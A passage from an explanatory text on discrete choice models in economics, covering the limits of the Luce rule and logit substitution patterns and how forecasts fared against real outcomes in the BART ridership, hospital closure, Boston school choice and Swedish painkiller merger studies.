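1. With the car and one bus, the remainder is 0.625 and the total salience is 1.25. The car gets 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 50 percent.
2. With two buses and no car, each bus gets 50 percent.
3. With the car and both buses, the remainder is still 0.625 but the total salience is 2.25. The car gets 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.278 = 44.4 percent, and each bus gets 27.8 percent.

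This is much better than the 33.3 percent that the Luce rule gives the car, but the formula has no term for how similar the buses are. If all pairs split evenly and the car's salience is s, the car's share against two buses is 1/(2 + s), so the result improves only because the car has low salience.

Any salience that reduces the share the car loses when a second bus is added also increases the share the bus loses when a second car is added. With two identical cars and one bus, the same numbers give each car 41.7 percent and the bus 16.7 percent. The bus should keep about half the travelers, and even the Luce rule would give it a third.

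The model relaxes the Luce rule in one respect. When an option disappears, the remaining ones gain in proportion to their salience instead of their shares, so a product with a small share can gain the most buyers. But these proportions are the same whichever option disappears. If a compact car and a luxury car have equal salience, they gain equally whether the car that leaves the market is another compact or another luxury car.

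The formula can also produce impossible shares. With three identical cars and one bus, the values add up to 1.125 and the bus's share is −7.1 percent. An analyst who chose these values and saliences to fit the original three options would have to change them before adding a third car.

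## Predictions checked against what people did

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulations, where the analyst knows the right answer because she created the data. The toothpaste experiment used real shoppers, but it only tested how they responded to prices within an existing set of options. A few economists have fitted a model to choices made before a railway opened, a hospital closed or two firms merged, then compared its predictions with what happened afterwards.

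A discrete choice model's prediction can be wrong because the model misrepresents how people choose, or because the analyst gave it wrong inputs, such as travel times, costs or the number of people choosing. Rerunning the model with the correct inputs can show how much of the error came from each.

### The BART forecasts

Logit's most famous success is a forecast for BART, the rapid transit railway that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15 percent of trips to work. His team surveyed commuters, fitted a logit model to their choices and forecast 6.3 percent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. ACCESS Magazine also reports that BART first forecast 258,500 riders for that year, about twice the 131,400 who came.

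McFadden added that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Kenneth Train gives the details in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). He fitted a logit model to data on 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. He then applied the model to workers sampled after BART opened, who could also take BART and reach it on foot, by bus or by car.

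The first two columns of figures in the table compare his forecast with the actual shares. For the last two, he removed the option of walking to a BART station, along with the four people who had chosen it.

| Way to work | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast, no walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Shared car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
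| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The last two columns match, to the decimal, the figures that McFadden later published in ACCESS Magazine. That well-known comparison therefore seems to leave out everyone who might have walked to a station. With all the options included, the model predicted almost twice as many BART passengers as there were. It predicted that 7.5 percent of workers would walk to BART, but 0.6 percent did.

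Even in the narrower comparison, the close match was partly luck. Four people made up 0.63 percent of the sample, so it contained about 635 workers. In a sample that size, BART's 6.2 percent share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a correct model would usually miss by more than a tenth of a point.

Train's logit overpredicted the total use of buses and BART by 37 percent. IIA would be expected to cause an error in this direction, since BART and the buses resemble each other. To test this explanation, he fitted two other models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then pick a particular bus or train. One model, in which the appeal of public transport depended only on the traveler's most likely bus or train, overpredicted by 35 percent. The other combined all the bus and train options roughly as a nested logit does,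 and overpredicted by 22 percent.

Train concluded that IIA was not the main cause, but his better alternative removed about two fifths of the excess, so the choice of model also mattered.

He blamed part of the rest on incorrect walking times. These came from a computer simulation of the transport network, and the 1975 version was adapted from a plan for 1980 that included many new bus lines. His colleagues took out the lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks. The average walk to a bus in the earlier sample was therefore 1.78 times as long as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed.

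The large error for walking to BART had a different cause. Nobody had used BART yet, so Train had to assume that walking to a train was as attractive as walking to a bus, apart from differences in time and cost. When he refitted the model to choices made after the opening, walking to BART was significantly less attractive than he had assumed. He found no significant difference between BART and buses in how much people minded the walking, waiting or riding time, so something he had not measured put them off BART. A nested or mixed logit fitted to the same early data would have needed the same assumption.

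### Measuring diversion

When an option disappears, the analyst can observe where its users go and compare this with the predicted diversion ratios. But as Conlon and Mortimer (2021) explain in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, where people go depends on why they left. A small price rise drives away only the buyers who were close to leaving, while withdrawing the product forces all its buyers to choose again.

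Suppose a car has 100 buyers. If it were withdrawn, 50 would buy a rival and 50 would buy no car. If the second group is three times as likely to leave after a small price rise, diversion to the outside option (buying no car) is 75 percent for the price rise and 50 percent for the withdrawal. Both figures are correct, because a small price rise drives away only some of the buyers and a withdrawal drives away all of them. Conlon and Mortimer found a difference in the same direction in a model of the American car market, where second choices, which correspond to a withdrawal, understated diversion to the outside option by around 30 percent compared with small price changes.

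They also showed that only under plain logit and linear demand is the diversion ratio the same whatever the size of the price change. An analyst who treats a measured ratio as constant therefore implicitly assumes one of these two models.

In markets with posted prices, such as the vending machines from which Conlon and Mortimer removed products in other work, the ratio for a small price change matters for a merger. Competition authorities often have to use the withdrawal figure instead. The British authority asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed, because it is hard to find enough people who would switch after a small price rise. For hospitals, the withdrawal figure is the right one, because most American patients do not pay the difference in price between hospitals and insurers negotiate by threatening to drop a hospital from their network.

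### Hospitals closed by disasters

Insurers rarely drop a hospital for reasons unrelated to demand, but disasters close hospitals without warning. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) studied six such closures in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*. An earthquake closed a hospital near Los Angeles, tornadoes closed one in rural Georgia and one in suburban Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy closed three in New York.

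They calculated actual diversion from the change in market shares. If a hospital with 10 percent of patients closes and a rival's share rises from 12 to 14 percent, diversion to that rival is 20 percent. Plain logit would predict 12/90, or 13 percent.

Raval and colleagues compared 94 such ratios with the predictions of eight models fitted to earlier admissions. The simplest was a plain logit that gave all patients in an area the same systematic utilities. The others let choices depend on travel time, and most also used age, diagnosis and other patient characteristics. The most flexible sorted patients into narrow groups and used each group's shares.

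All eight models predicted too little diversion to the hospitals that gained the most patients. In the full sample, when 20 percent of patients actually went to a hospital, the most flexible model predicted about 15 percent on average. Among patients whose treatment could not wait, when actual diversion was 10 points higher, plain logit's prediction was only about 4 points higher. Models with travel time and a separate constant for each hospital did better, at about 6 points.

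Adding more patient characteristics to those models improved their predictions of which hospital a patient would choose, but not their diversion ratios. The most flexible model predicted individual choices best, but its diversion ratios were about as biased as those of a model with only travel time and hospital constants. An analyst who picked a model by its fit to individual choices could therefore put a lot of work into details that make no difference to a merger analysis.

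The models predicted that too few patients would go to nearby hospitals and too many to distant ones. The most flexible model overestimated diversion to the outside option (small or faraway hospitals) by an average of 7.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that people who used the closed hospital disliked traveling more than neighbors of the same age and with the same illness, a difference that a logit without random tastes leaves out.

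To test this, Raval and colleagues took the simple travel-time model and let the dislike of travel vary randomly between patients. This reduced the bias by 20 to 25 percent. The improvement held up when they chose the amount of variation using all but one of the disasters and tested it on the remaining one. This method still relies on data from after closures, which an analyst studying a proposed merger would not normally have.

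Differences in where doctors send patients explain some of the remaining error. Raval and colleagues give an example in which two doctors each treat half the patients. The first sends 40 percent to the hospital that later closes, 30 percent to hospital A and 30 percent to hospital B. The second sends 60 percent to the hospital that closes and 40 percent to B. Overall, A has 15 percent of patients and B has 35 percent, so logit predicts that A will receive 30 percent of the closed hospital's patients and B will receive 70 percent. But 60 percent of those patients see the second doctor, who never uses A, so they all go to B. The other 40 percent split evenly between the two hospitals, so A gets 20 percent and B gets 80.

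In this example the doctors keep their habits, but after the storm in New York many doctors changed theirs. The most flexible model predicted that Lenox Hill Hospital would receive 7 percent of the patients displaced from NYU Langone, a leading academic hospital. It received 20 percent. Lenox Hill had invited NYU's doctors to work there, and 45 percent of those doctors' admissions after the storm were to Lenox Hill. Total admissions by NYU's regular doctors fell by 60 percent, and those by regular doctors at the other two closed New York hospitals fell by 87 and 94 percent, so many patients probably had to find a new doctor as well as a new hospital.

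No model of patients' tastes could have predicted Lenox Hill's invitation to the New York doctors, so logit should not be blamed for the whole error. But the invitation cannot explain the similar errors in California, Georgia and Oklahoma. Raval and colleagues also found little sign that full hospitals were turning patients away. Five New York hospitals filled up after the storm, which should have made the models overestimate diversion to them, but the models underestimated it for three and were right about the other two.

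### School choice in Boston

Researchers who already know the outcome may unintentionally choose a model that fits it. Pathak and Shi (2018) avoided this in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* by publishing their forecasts before families in Boston made their choices.

Boston parents rank public schools, and the algorithm that assigns places gives them no reason to misstate their preferences. In 2014 the city changed which schools each family could rank. For a typical applicant to K1, the first kindergarten year, the reform removed sixteen schools, added three and kept nine. For each of 14 neighborhoods, Pathak and Shi forecast children's chances of getting into a better school, how far they would travel and how many would be left without a place.

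They compared plain logit and mixed logit with a rule of thumb that needed no estimation. Under the rule, families rank a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then a suitable language program. They rank the remaining schools by test results, and equally good schools by distance, closest first.

Both logits predicted better than the rule of thumb for K1. For K2, the next year, the rule did about as well overall and slightly better on two of the three outcomes. This was surprising because the logits had clearly predicted better in most comparisons when Pathak and Shi practiced on earlier data.

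The main problem was the forecast of who would apply. More children than expected continued from K1 to K2, and fewer new families applied. The school system had also changed its language test, so fewer children qualified for programs for English learners. When Pathak and Shi reran the models with the actual applicants, the logits beat the rule of thumb in both years. The rule had done well in K2 only because its errors about families' choices happened to offset the errors in the applicant forecast. For example, the rule predicted that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 percent did.

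Refitting the logits to the choices made after the reform hardly improved their predictions. The preferences that Pathak and Shi had estimated from the old menus therefore carried over to the new ones, even though the city also changed how it presented the schools.

The forecasts were still less accurate than they appeared. In the practice run, where the menus did not change, the logit models' 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual outcome only about 70 percent of the time. These intervals allowed for uncertainty about the applicants, the estimates and the lottery, but not for the possibility that the model was wrong.

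Pathak and Shi also asked whether the errors could have led the city to choose a different plan. Nobody can observe the results of the plans that Boston rejected, so their benchmark was a logit fitted to the new choices and applicants. With the actual applicants, the original logit reversed 5 percent of the comparisons between plans. With the forecast applicants, it reversed 16 percent, and the rule of thumb reversed nearly a third. In this case, a better forecast of who would apply would have helped more than a better choice model.

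Mixed logit gave almost the same results as plain logit throughout. Pathak and Shi had published its specification before the reform, but the model took so long to estimate that they could not finish in time.

### A merger of painkiller makers

Predicting the effect of a merger is harder, because the analyst has to model the firms as well as the buyers. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, compared a prediction they had made for the Swedish competition authority with what happened to prices. In 2009, GlaxoSmithKline bought AstraZeneca's Swedish painkiller business. The two companies had been the only sellers of paracetamol, which made up 42 percent of the market.

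Their nested logit accounted for many buyers wanting a particular active substance, and it predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by up to 34 percent. The authority approved the merger anyway, partly because it expected the coming deregulation of pharmacies to increase competition. Within a month, the merging firms' prices had risen by about 42 percent, and they stayed high for the two years studied.

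The increase was 35 percent relative to rivals' prices, close to the forecast. However, rivals may have raised their own prices because of the merger, in which case the comparison understates the merger's effect.

Plain logit would have missed most of the competition between the two firms, because it predicts substitution from market shares and ignores the active substance. AstraZeneca had 31.5 percent of sales and GlaxoSmithKline 10.6 percent. Even if nobody stopped buying painkillers, logit would predict that only 35 percent of GlaxoSmithKline's lost sales went to AstraZeneca, and 15 percent of AstraZeneca's to GlaxoSmithKline.

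The nested logit's more detailed predictions were less accurate. It predicted a larger price rise for GlaxoSmithKline's brand than for AstraZeneca's. Such models typically predict a larger rise for the smaller firm, because it usually loses more of its buyers to its new partner than the larger firm does. Both firms actually raised their prices by about the same percentage. The model also predicted that other firms would hardly react, but Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), the later version of the study, reports that some raised prices by more than 10 percent. The merging firms therefore lost less market share than predicted.

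Björnerstedt and Verboven consider two explanations unrelated to how buyers choose. Costs may have risen after the merger, or the firms may have partly colluded. Either would make the choice model look worse than it is. These explanations are difficult to separate because the pharmacy reform took place in the same period. Their review of earlier merger studies, including several of airlines, found that simulations were usually right about the general pattern of price changes but less reliable about their size.

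### When a simple model is good enough

Plain logit is often less wrong about totals than about individual products, because switching between products cancels out of a total. Suppose the mixed logit with two groups of buyers is true in the earlier market with two compact cars and a luxury car. A plain logit fitted to this market has the right own-price response for compact A, but predicts that far too few of A's lost buyers switch to compact B.

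If a tax raises the price of all three cars by the same small amount d, total car sales in the plain logit fall by α × 0.5 × 0.5 × d, or 0.25αd. In the mixed logit, price sensitivity has to be 1.25α to give A the same own-price response. Since 22 percent of one group and 78 percent of the other buy no car, total sales fall by 1.25α × 0.22 × 0.78 × d, or about 0.215αd. Plain logit overestimates the fall by only 16 percent.

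Some of this accuracy is luck. Plain logit overestimates the share of a compact's lost buyers who will buy no car, but underestimates that share for the luxury car, predicting 55.6 percent when the true figure is 86.6 percent. The two errors partly offset each other when all the prices rise together, but they would not if the tax applied only to luxury cars.

A nested logit that puts every product in one group and the outside option on its own is only slightly more complicated than a plain logit. Conlon and Mortimer found that it recovers diversion to the outside option well but understates diversion to the closest substitutes. In the car example, setting λ to about 0.55 matches the 38.9 percent of A's lost buyers who buy no car. The model still divides the rest in proportion to market share, so it predicts that 40.7 percent go to compact B and 20.4 percent to the luxury car, when the true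 figures are 56.7 and 4.4 percent. It is therefore suitable for estimating how many of A's lost buyers would leave the market, but not for studying a merger between A and B.

Plain logit can also be good enough when the analyst observes the differences between people that affect their choices. In the earlier town of commuters and families, a single plain logit overpredicted the cargo bike's share after shops withdrew the city bike. If the analyst knows who commutes, she can fit a separate plain logit to each group and get the share exactly right, because no hidden differences remain for a mixed logit to capture.

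Pathak and Shi explain that mixed logit added so little in Boston because they knew the walking distance from every child's home to every school and each family's full ranking. The new options were also easier to predict than BART had been, because other families had already ranked those schools.

In the hospital study, Raval and colleagues had records of each patient's postal code, age and diagnosis, but letting the dislike of travel vary randomly still improved the predictions. Their result may differ from Pathak and Shi's partly because Pathak and Shi predicted outcomes for whole neighborhoods, where unusual families tend to average out. A diversion ratio concerns only the people who had chosen one particular hospital, and they may have chosen it for reasons that the records do not show.
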